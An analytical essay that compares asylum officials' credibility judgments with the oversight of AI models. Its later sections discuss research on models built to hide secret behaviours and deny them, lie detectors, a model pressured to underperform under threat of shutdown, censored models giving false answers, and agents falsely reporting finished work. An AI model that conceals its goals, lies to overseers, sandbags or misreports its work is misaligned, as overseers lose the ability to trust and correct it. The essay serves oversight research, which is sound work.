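Nobody can say how often asylum officials decide correctly, and even a high accuracy rate would not show that they are good at judging credibility. In a country where 84% of applicants did not qualify for protection, an office that refused everyone without an interview would be right 84% of the time. An official can also wrongly disbelieve an applicant's account of an arrest and still reach the correct result, if the arrest would not have been enough to qualify her.

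The respondents thought that bias influenced their colleagues' decisions (44%) more than their own (39%). An early report on 12 people, *Cognitive Bias in Asylum Decision-Making in Europe* (Appiah, 2025), was inconclusive, with ratings of 32% for colleagues and 30% for themselves. (Those 12 put their countries' accuracy even higher, at 92%.) A later report on 140 people, *European Asylum Decision-Makers' Beliefs about Cognitive Bias in Refugee Status Determination* (Appiah, Selim and colleagues), found 44% and 38%. The three reports appear to describe stages of a single survey, so they don't independently confirm one another. People who volunteer for a survey about bias may really be less biased than their colleagues, but forensic examiners have shown the same pattern.

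Most of the 110 officials accepted that their expectations could affect how they judged an applicant. They also tended to agree (5.6 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7) that officials who consciously set their expectations aside are less likely to be influenced by them. The researchers call this an illusion of control, and think it is more effective to look for alternative explanations or have two people assess a case. Only 32% had received training on cognitive bias, and they were just as likely as the rest to think themselves less biased than others. Without feedback, an official who wrongly believes she has set her expectations aside is unlikely to find out.

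### When judges disagree

Disagreement between judges is indirect evidence of error. If two judges hear the same account and only one believes that the police detained the applicant, one of them is wrong, though an outsider can't tell which.

Grant rates can reveal such disagreement when judges receive similar cases. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and one judge grants 70% of claims while another grants 30%. If half of the applicants deserve asylum, each judge must be wrong in at least 20% of cases. If 70% deserve it, the first judge may make no errors, but the second must be wrong in at least 40% of cases. Whatever the true share, the two error rates average at least 20%. Grant rates don't set an upper limit on error, because if half of the applicants deserve asylum, two judges who each grant 50% of claims could both be granting the wrong half.

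Judges can also believe the same facts but disagree about the law, for instance about whether a fear is "well-founded". A gap in their grant rates therefore doesn't measure only errors about credibility.

American immigration judges have long differed in how often they grant asylum. The 2007 book *Refugee Roulette* reported that women judges granted asylum 44% more often than men, according to *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (Raman, Vera and Manna, 2022). Judges who had worked for immigration law firms or non-profit organisations were also more likely to grant it. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still found differences between judges after allowing for the court and the type of case.

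Raman and colleagues analysed nearly six million proceedings from cases that began before January 2022. They conclude that the political climate and the individual judge together explain 58.5% of the variation in decisions, and that these matter more than the merits of the case. Their data can't support the second conclusion because it included no information about the merits. They treated cases as similar if the applicants had the same nationality and the same court decided them within the same five-year period. Two Guatemalans' cases could count as similar even if one had fled a death squad and the other had a much weaker claim. The evidence that judges differ is sounder, since random assignment of cases to judges should even out differences in merit over many cases.

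The same official may also judge similar cases differently. In *Inconsistencies in repeated refugee status decisions*, Pärnamets, Tagesson and Wallin (2020) asked staff at the Swedish Migration Agency to read a series of short descriptions of asylum seekers and rate how likely they would be to grant each one refugee status. The first, middle and last cases matched on the features that should matter to the decision, but the ratings fell significantly over the series. They fell more among staff who had worked at the agency longer, and less among those with greater responsibility and additional training. The researchers suggest that compassion fades with repetition. The experiment used short descriptions instead of interviews, and it can't show whether the early ratings were too generous or the late ones too harsh.

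A much larger Swedish study by Henrik Andersson, Kristoffer Jutvik and Linna Martén, published in August 2026, examined about 55,000 first-time applications and 814 officials from 2020 to 2023. Uppsala University's *Does it matter which Migration Agency official handles or decides an asylum case?* reports that the study found no significant difference in grant rates between male and female officials, lawyers and other staff, or more and less experienced officials.

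This is reassuring about those characteristics, but individual officials may still differ. If one woman grants 70% of comparable claims and another grants 30%, and the men vary in the same way, the averages for men and women will match. In a 2018 master's thesis on Swedish officials, Wendsjö found that a few differed greatly from the rest and deliberately used their discretion to reach results closer to their own values. Comparing the averages for men and women could easily miss such officials.

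### What an appeal can reveal

Appeals are the closest thing most asylum officials have to feedback. Strömwall and colleagues recommend that legal systems report later developments in a case to the people who first handled it, and an asylum office could do this with court rulings. But a successful appeal doesn't prove that the applicant told the truth. The judge may have had a new medical report, conditions in the applicant's country may have worsened, or the official may have given bad reasons for a correct decision. In the case of the young man from Sierra Leone, the Court of Appeal rejected most of the tribunal's reasons without finding that his story was true.

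A failed appeal doesn't prove that the applicant lied. The appeal judge usually hears the same account as the first decision-maker and may draw the same mistaken conclusion from a contradiction in it.

The cases that reach a court are also unrepresentative. Suppose an office refuses 100 people, 50 of them appeal, and 20 win. The 40% success rate can't be applied to all 100 refusals, because some of the people who didn't appeal may have had weak claims, and others may have had strong claims but no lawyer. Applicants who won protection by lying don't appeal, so an official who studied only the court's reversals would learn nothing about wrongful grants, and could most easily avoid reversals by believing everybody.

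### Giving a model a secret

Researchers can build models whose faults they know and test whether an overseer finds them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another invented citations about AI safety. The team taught each behaviour to some models with example conversations and to others with invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

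Another AI, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its secret. It succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% of the time with the best additional tool, which generated varied pieces of text for the model to continue.

The results depended heavily on how the team had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest models, which had learned their secrets from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on the hardest, which had learned theirs from conversations and had the stronger training. An overseer that had practised only on the easiest models would badly overestimate its ability to investigate harder ones.

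A tool meant to make the models more honest reduced the investigator's success rate to 22.3%. It altered the models' internal activity, and they often reported faults they did not have, which led the investigator to follow false leads.

All 56 models in the benchmark had a secret, so the results can't show how often the investigator would accuse a model that had none. Similarly, an asylum office that practised only on known liars wouldn't learn how often it would reject honest people.

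Human auditors have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. In another exercise, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

### Scoring lie detectors

Other benchmarks test whether a detector can tell if a particular statement is a lie. Cooney and colleagues compared lies that models were prompted to tell with lies that models had learned to tell in training. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest statements it accepts. Guessing gives 50%. On the same measure, the people in Bond and DePaulo's review scored 54%, though they faced a very different task.

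| What the detector uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity during the statement | 85% | 52% |
| Internal activity when the model answers "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 85% | 50% |

All three did well on prompted lies, but two scored near chance on trained ones. A fourth detector, a separate model that read the whole transcript including the chain of thought, scored 82% on trained lies. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples in which the model's reasoning clearly revealed its hidden belief. They also report that *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 benchmark containing both prompted and trained lies, found near-chance results in many settings.

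In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried to improve lie detection with practice and feedback. They collected about 200,000 examples from 12 situations. In one, a model playing chess faced shutdown if it played too well. They trained Gemma models to recognise half of the types of lie and tested them on the other half.

On the types of lie used in training, the chance that a detector rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random true statement rose from 60% to 95%. On new types it reached only 70% to 75%, hardly better than before training. The detectors seem to have learned from feedback what particular kinds of lie look like.

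A larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 98% to 99% without any special training when the researchers simply asked about the lies. Anthropic researchers used the same approach in November 2025. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of that work, reports that models tested in five settings scored 82% to 88% on the same measure when classifying their own lies. These results are compatible with the evidence that models explain themselves badly, because a model that contradicts a fact it knows can spot the falsehood by rereading the conversation, but the conversation may contain no trace of why it chose an answer.

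### Did the model know it was lying?

Building a model that says false things is easier than showing that it knows they are false. In a discussion of their study, Cooney and colleagues describe a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe the sky is green, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had built and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly concealed.

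The researchers had trained some models to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. To check these models, they looked for signs of the belief in new situations. When the user asked one model to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine form of the verb. Across such tests, models assumed the learned gender 60% of the time in one version and 78% in another.

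Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this check. Finding out what a model really believes is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies they can detect in some setting, and the test may leave out the lies that are hardest to detect.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separated lies from honest mistakes and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Hopkins and colleagues took some of their scenarios from that benchmark. They asked a model a question in neutral terms, asked again under pressure, and labelled conflicting answers a possible lie. Then they had GPT-5 review each case with full information, and about 25% of the labels changed. Some of the original "lies" were probably random variation in the model's answers.

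Researchers can also make ordinary scoring errors. Cooney and colleagues repeated an influential 2025 study in which a detector reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. They found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for flagging an answer, and after they corrected it, the detector caught 73% of lies. They could find the problem because the code was public and the right answers were known. An asylum office that overestimated its accuracy in the same way would have no such check.

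### Lies that nobody planted

A detector that works on planted lies may fail on lies that arise in ordinary training or use. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that simple classifiers could detect models built to misbehave on a signal, but they left open whether the method would work on naturally deceptive models. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* reports that in a later lie-detection contest, each of the five classifiers tested on internal activity tended to rate lies as more truthful than true statements on at least one unfamiliar set of examples.

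*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies falsehoods that were not created for a test. Chinese developers train their models to avoid politically sensitive subjects, and Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong. They sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they appear to have learned the facts. The researchers put together 90 such questions and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts.

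Asking a censored model to judge its own answers worked almost as well as asking an uncensored one. This is encouraging because it suggests that simply asking can also work on models that weren't built for experiments. But developers had still trained these models to censor the subjects, and the answers concerned public events, so another model could supply the facts. A model that misreports its own motives may be much harder to catch.

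Models' everyday dishonesty may also differ from guarding a secret. The LessWrong essay *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* argues that current models oversell their work and claim to have finished before they have, but do not show the lasting, coherent deceptiveness of a human liar. If so, a model trained to hide one belief is a poor substitute for a coding agent that carelessly reports success. Models also often suspect they are being tested, which could make a planted case even less like ordinary work.

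An overseer can check how well the planted cases predict a detector's performance by collecting false reports from real jobs. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 planted lies. The overseer then compares a random sample of agents' reports with the logs and finds 40 false ones, of which the detector had flagged only 18. The detector therefore catches about 45% of the false reports in that work, half the rate the planted cases suggested. This check would still miss false statements about an agent's reasons or inner states, because the logs could not expose them.

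## Which mistake should the rules guard against, and do rules change judgments?

An adjudicator who becomes slower to disbelieve applicants will reject fewer truthful ones and accept more dishonest ones. Canadian courts regard rejecting a truthful applicant as the worse mistake, and their rules lean towards believing applicants. With a language model, the worse mistake depends on what the model has said, because wrongly trusting an assurance of safety can do far more harm than an unnecessary check. It is unclear how much rules change what people believe, and some rules may change only the reasons people give.

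### Why refugee law leans towards belief

Evans Cameron (2019), in *Toward 'fair, transparent and protection-sensitive' credibility judgments*, argues that no legal decision-maker can be neutral between the two mistakes. Someone has to settle how sure an adjudicator must be and what to do when she can't decide, and any answer favours one side. Criminal law favours the accused, on the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted. Evans Cameron thinks refugee law should favour the applicant because, as in criminal law, a mistake can have terrible consequences and the person facing them is especially vulnerable.

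She also argues from the structure of refugee law. States promise not to send refugees back to persecution, and a person becomes a refugee by meeting the Convention's definition, whether or not any state has recognised it. A refugee whose claim a state refuses is therefore still a refugee, whereas an innocent man convicted by a criminal court is guilty in law until another court overturns the verdict. Deporting the refugee breaks the state's promise, while granting someone asylum by mistake does not. States can't avoid all mistakes, but they can design their rules to make wrongful refusals less likely.

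*The Wrong Mistake*, a chapter of Evans Cameron's 2018 book, finds the same preference in the rulings of Canada's Federal Court, which has called the possible consequences of a wrongful refusal "terrifying". The court is concerned with how bad such refusals are, not how common.

Canadian adjudicators must also presume that an applicant's sworn statements are true unless there is reason to doubt them. The rule comes from the Federal Court of Appeal's decision in *Maldonado v. Minister of Employment and Immigration* (1979). Maldonado, a Chilean socialist, swore that the military had held him for eight days after the 1973 coup and tortured him three times a day. He moved to Argentina, returned to Chile in February 1978 and left for Canada the next month. He also swore that the military had since questioned his wife about him, and produced a letter from her. The immigration board doubted this,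 partly because he had left Chile without any trouble. Two of the three judges set out the presumption and found no valid reason for the board's doubt.

The third judge would have upheld the refusal. He pointed out that Maldonado had given two versions of how he got his passport, and that his wife had written her letter when she knew he was applying for refugee status.

According to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Assessment of credibility in claims for refugee protection*, the presumption does not cover an applicant's deductions or beliefs about things outside his direct knowledge. If a man swears that soldiers searched his house, the adjudicator should presume that they did, but need not accept his guess that a neighbour sent them. The presumption is also only a starting point. The judges in *Maldonado* did not specify how strong a reason for doubt must be, and Canadian adjudicators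 often treat a contradiction as reason enough.

In Britain, applicants may get the benefit of the doubt, which UNHCR's handbook recommends for those who have made a genuine effort to support their story. The Upper Tribunal held in *KS v The Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2014) that this is a general guideline, not a rule of law, and that judges need not save it for the end of their assessment, although the handbook suggests doing so.

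### How sure is sure enough?

Evans Cameron prefers not to put a number on how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful grant, because she finds the long debate about ratios such as ten to one distracting. But an adjudicator needs at least a rough number to know how much doubt is too much.

Let p be the probability that an account is false. Disbelieving a true account costs *a*, believing a false one costs *b*, and a correct decision costs nothing. An adjudicator who disbelieves the account is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × *a*. One who believes it is wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of p × *b*. Disbelief is the cheaper choice when

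p × *b* > (1 − p) × *a*, which is the same as p > *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

If disbelieving a true account and believing a false one are equally bad, the adjudicator should disbelieve an applicant only when the probability that they are lying is above 50%. If disbelieving a true account is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%, so the adjudicator should believe some applicants who are probably lying.

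In the invented group of 60 truthful applicants and 40 liars, an office that disbelieves everyone who contradicts themselves wrongly rejects 30 people and accepts 8 false accounts. If each wrongful rejection counts as nine units of harm and each false account accepted counts as one, the total is 270 plus 8, or 278. Believing everybody results in only 40. To raise the chance of a lie from 40% to 90%, a cue would need a likelihood ratio of 13.5. Even in the most successful experiment described earlier, a low score for detail had a ratio of only about 8.

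British courts have applied a similar standard. Even a 10% chance of persecution may be enough for protection, according to EIN's *MAH (Egypt) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2023), an account of a Court of Appeal ruling. That figure is the risk the applicant faces if he goes home, not the chance that he is telling the truth. But suppose he is certain to be persecuted if his story is true and safe if it is false. A court that protects him at a 10% risk then accepts a 90% chance that his story is false, as if a wrongful refusal were nine times as bad as a wrongful grant.

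For newer claims, British judges must decide on the balance of probabilities whether the applicant has a characteristic, such as a political opinion, that could cause a fear of persecution. The law now treats the two mistakes on that question as about equally bad. In a later case, the Upper Tribunal noted "considerable uncertainty" about what the new test requires judges to decide.

### The cost of believing too many people

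The main objection to such a high threshold is that it would protect applicants but harm the asylum system. Critics have told Evans Cameron that officials would have to accept everybody, which would encourage fraud until the system became unsustainable.

She replies that courts still convict despite the maxim about guilty men going free, because judges and juries often feel sure enough. She argues that adjudicators would also keep refusing claims, since people think they can spot liars even when they can't. This reassurance is strange because it depends on adjudicators being overconfident. If they knew how weak their cues were, they would hardly ever be 90% sure of a lie without outside evidence, and the critics would be right that nearly everyone would be believed.

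Her other reply is that adjudicators' job is to decide the case in front of them. A judge who convicted a man despite serious doubts, to discourage other criminals, would treat him unfairly, and controlling migration is likewise a job for governments rather than adjudicators. That is a good reason for individual adjudicators not to raise *b* on their own initiative, but it doesn't settle how high a legislature should set it.

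The formula shows what the critics would need to prove. At nine to one, believing everybody does less harm than disbelieving everybody until there are more than nine liars for each truthful applicant. But *b* may rise as false claims increase, because they could lengthen the wait for honest applicants or lead voters to support harsher laws. Whether lenient rules would attract that many false claims is an empirical question, and the argument over the BBC's investigation showed that nobody knows how common false claims are now.

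### Assurances and confessions

Suppose a coding agent says that its change to a database will not delete any customer records. An overseer who disbelieves it will hold the change back until someone has checked. Checking a true assurance wastes a few hours, but believing a false one could mean losing the records. If believing a false assurance is nine times as bad, the overseer should ask for a check once the chance that the assurance is false passes a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, even if the agent is probably right.

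A weak cue is more useful at this threshold than at 90%. If 7% of the agent's assurances are false, and contradictions are 1.6 times as common in false ones (the same ratio as in the asylum example), then a contradiction raises the chance that the assurance is false to about 11%, which is enough to justify a check. For the asylum applicant, the same cue raised the chance of a lie to 52%, far short of the 90% needed for disbelief.

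A confession again reverses which mistake is worse. If the agent admits that it has already deleted records, following up a false admission wastes some time, while ignoring a true one may mean that nobody restores the data. If ignoring a true admission is nine times as bad as following up a false one, the overseer should follow up unless the admission is at least 90% likely to be false. In the earlier example, where 18 of 28 admissions were false, that would mean investigating all 28. The 90% threshold would be lower if following up meant shutting down a hospital's booking system rather than reading a log.

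The *Maldonado* presumption is therefore a sensible way to treat a model's confessions, but an overseer who extended it to the model's assurances would be reckless. In asylum, wrongful disbelief mainly harms the applicant. When an overseer wrongly believes a model's assurance, the harm may fall on customers or strangers who had no say in the decision. The overseer should also require stronger evidence when the action could do more damage, since a false assurance about a spelling correction does much less harm than one about a customer database.

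### Why demeanour misleads

Rules against relying on demeanour are a good test of whether rules work, because the instruction is simple and the evidence against using demeanour is strong. In *MAH (Egypt)*, the Court of Appeal remarked that relying too much on demeanour can be dangerous. British guidance forbids relying on it, but the Canadian board still lists it as something adjudicators may consider.

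Evans Cameron explains that popular advice on spotting liars rests on two theories. One is that liars are more nervous, so they fidget or look away. The other is that lying takes more mental effort, so liars hesitate or stumble over words. But an honest refugee may be more frightened than an impostor because she has more to lose, and describing her own torture may take more effort than reciting an invented story.

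In *The importance of looking credible*, Rogers, Fox and Herlihy (2014) tested how signs of post-traumatic stress disorder affect how credible an asylum seeker seems. An actor performed the same asylum interview, based on a published survivor's story, in four ways. He showed signs of trauma in some versions, behaviour associated with lying in some, and both in one. Each of 118 students watched one version and rated its credibility from 1 (most) to 10 (least).

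| Performance | Viewers | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of trauma | 31 | 4.51 |
| Signs of deception | 28 | 5.52 |
| Few signs of either | 30 | 5.56 |
| Signs of both | 29 | 6.38 |

The researchers had expected signs of trauma to make the man less credible, because people also associate fidgeting and averted eyes with lying. Overall, these signs made no difference. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, the only reliable difference was between the version with signs of trauma alone and the version with signs of both trauma and deception. Later summaries make broader claims. Turner compares the mixed version with the one showing only deception, and Herlihy and colleagues write that signs of trauma or depression led to harsher ratings.

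The viewers' written comments are more worrying than the averages. Several viewers of the trauma version took his hesitations as a sign of distress, while viewers of the mixed version mostly thought similar hesitations meant he was making things up. One viewer of the trauma version decided he was lying because he stopped shaking when he stopped talking about the trauma. When he showed few signs of distress or lying, many complained that he wasn't upset enough, although some survivors become emotionally numb. Viewers seem to have compared him with their own idea of a victim and then interpreted his behaviour to fit.

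The viewers were students with an average age of 20, and all of them saw the same actor. Rogers and colleagues also cite a study in which a witness's emotion did not affect how credible court judges found her, so experienced adjudicators may do better, though they don't always. *The Wrong Mistake* describes a Canadian refusal in which an adjudicator disbelieved a woman partly because she had shown "no problems in her manner of testifying". The same adjudicator had recorded that she was sobbing and could not breathe properly, and the hearing had stopped so she could go to hospital.

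### Telling people to ignore it

In the mock hearing described earlier, Evans Cameron, Rehaag and Friesen found that telling participants to disregard demeanour made them cite it less often but did not significantly change whether they believed the applicant, how confident they were or how thoroughly they justified their conclusions. The participants were all students on a single course.

The researchers suggest that the instruction may have hidden the influence of demeanour instead of removing it, perhaps without the participants realising. In a real case, this could protect a bad decision from appeal. A court can overturn a refusal that cites an applicant's averted eyes, but it can't easily do so if the averted eyes influenced an official who cited only a wrong date.

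The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Suppose demeanour led 10 people in 100 to believe an applicant they would otherwise have disbelieved, and led another 10 to do the opposite. An instruction that removed this influence would change 20 verdicts but leave the totals the same. Another possibility is that demeanour had little effect from the start, and participants mentioned it only to support conclusions they had reached in other ways. A stronger test would combine the two experiments by showing people different performances of the same script, with and without the instruction. If the instruction works, it should shrink the difference in belief between the performances.

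In an earlier experiment, reported in *Experimenting with Credibility in Refugee Adjudication*, Rehaag and Evans Cameron used law students as adjudicators. Evans Cameron cites it as confirming that people may justify a quick judgment with reasons that did not influence it.

In her 2019 lecture, Evans Cameron discussed the complaint that legal rules change only how officials write their decisions. She accepted that officials partly work backwards from their conclusions, and said no rule could have restrained one official who had refused about 172 claims in a row. But she thought clear law and good evidence would help open-minded adjudicators and could do no harm. The later experiment, which she co-wrote, suggests that a badly chosen rule could do harm by making the same judgment look better reasoned.

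### Better guidance

Sweden has tried explaining the research to officials instead of just telling them what to ignore. Granhag, Landström and Nordin (2017) wrote *Värdering av muntliga utsagor* (Evaluating oral statements), a guide for migration cases, in close cooperation with the Swedish Migration Agency. It distinguishes a statement's reliability, meaning how well it matches what happened, from a person's credibility, meaning how trustworthy they seem. Officials should judge the statement, because impressions of the person vary widely between observers and can influence the rest of the assessment.

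The guide then covers interviewing, memory and culture, and lists criteria for reliability, including detail, admitted uncertainty and consistency over time. Its foreword warns against using it as another checklist to speed up the work, but a busy official could easily do so. Using several criteria may not help either, since extra cues made people less accurate in experiments by Verschuere and colleagues.

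Granhag and colleagues argue that judgments based on research will be correct more often over many cases, though any one of them may still be wrong. That is plausible, but an asylum office would struggle to confirm it without knowing which claims were true.

Herlihy and colleagues want asylum systems to supply psychological research the way they already supply country-of-origin information. UNHCR encourages adjudicators to use general information about a country, but for psychology it recommends expert reports on the individual applicant. Such reports are expensive and often unavailable. *Mental Health Expertise in Refugee Status Decision-Making*, an Australian study that followed 52 applicants, describes how the reports can also cause confusion.

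One model for the proposal is the Canadian board's research service, which typically takes 3 to 15 days to answer a specific question about a country. Another is Britain's clinical guidelines, for which expert groups review the evidence on a disease and agree on statements that doctors can use. For asylum, the group would include psychologists, a statistician, refugee lawyers and adjudicators. Herlihy and colleagues don't think this would threaten adjudicators' independence, since the duty to consult country information doesn't. They know of no asylum system that ensures adjudicators use such research. Supplying the research may not be enough, since the Montreal adjudicator gave no weight to Evans Cameron's article.

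The Baseline Paper Series, a current project, provides only research that could prevent wrongful disbelief. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that the papers show adjudicators when behaviour is unremarkable, but never when it is remarkable. If many people misdate an assault, an adjudicator has no good reason to be surprised that an applicant did. But if nearly everyone in a study remembered something, an applicant who forgot it may still be honest, because she may differ from the people studied. The *FAQ* accepts that this approach will sometimes lead adjudicators to believe false testimony, and considers that the less harmful mistake.

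Leaving out research that points towards lying builds the preference for belief into the evidence as well as the threshold. An adjudicator who already requires 90% certainty before disbelieving anyone then favours the applicant twice. The omission makes more sense where adjudicators refuse people on slight doubts. Guidance on judging a model's safety assurances could do the opposite by listing the reassuring features that are also common in false reports, such as exact times and numbers.

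### Testing a rubric

Developers often give the people or models that judge AI outputs a rubric, which is a set of written scoring instructions. Suppose a company uses a model to judge coding agents' reports and finds that it often accepts false reports when they are polished. The company adds a line to the rubric telling the model to ignore polish, and the model's explanations stop mentioning polish. This doesn't show that the model now ignores it, because the explanations are also AI testimony and may leave out what influenced the verdicts.

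The company can test the verdicts by writing two versions of each of 100 reports, one polished and one plain, with the same facts. Suppose that before the change the judge believed 70 of the polished versions and 50 of the plain ones, and mentioned polish in 40 of its explanations. Afterwards it believes 69 and 51, and mentions polish in 5. The judge mentions polish far less often, but it still believes 18 more polished versions than plain ones, down from 20. A model can judge both versions in separate sessions, but a person might recognise the second version, so the company should give the two versions to different people.

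The company should also include reports that it knows to be true or false, because a judge that stops relying on polish may start relying on a worse cue. It can test the threshold similarly, by keeping the reports the same and changing only the rubric's description of the harm each mistake would cause. If the judge requires no more checks when a false assurance would destroy a customer database than when it would leave a spelling error, the rubric has not changed how much doubt the judge accepts.
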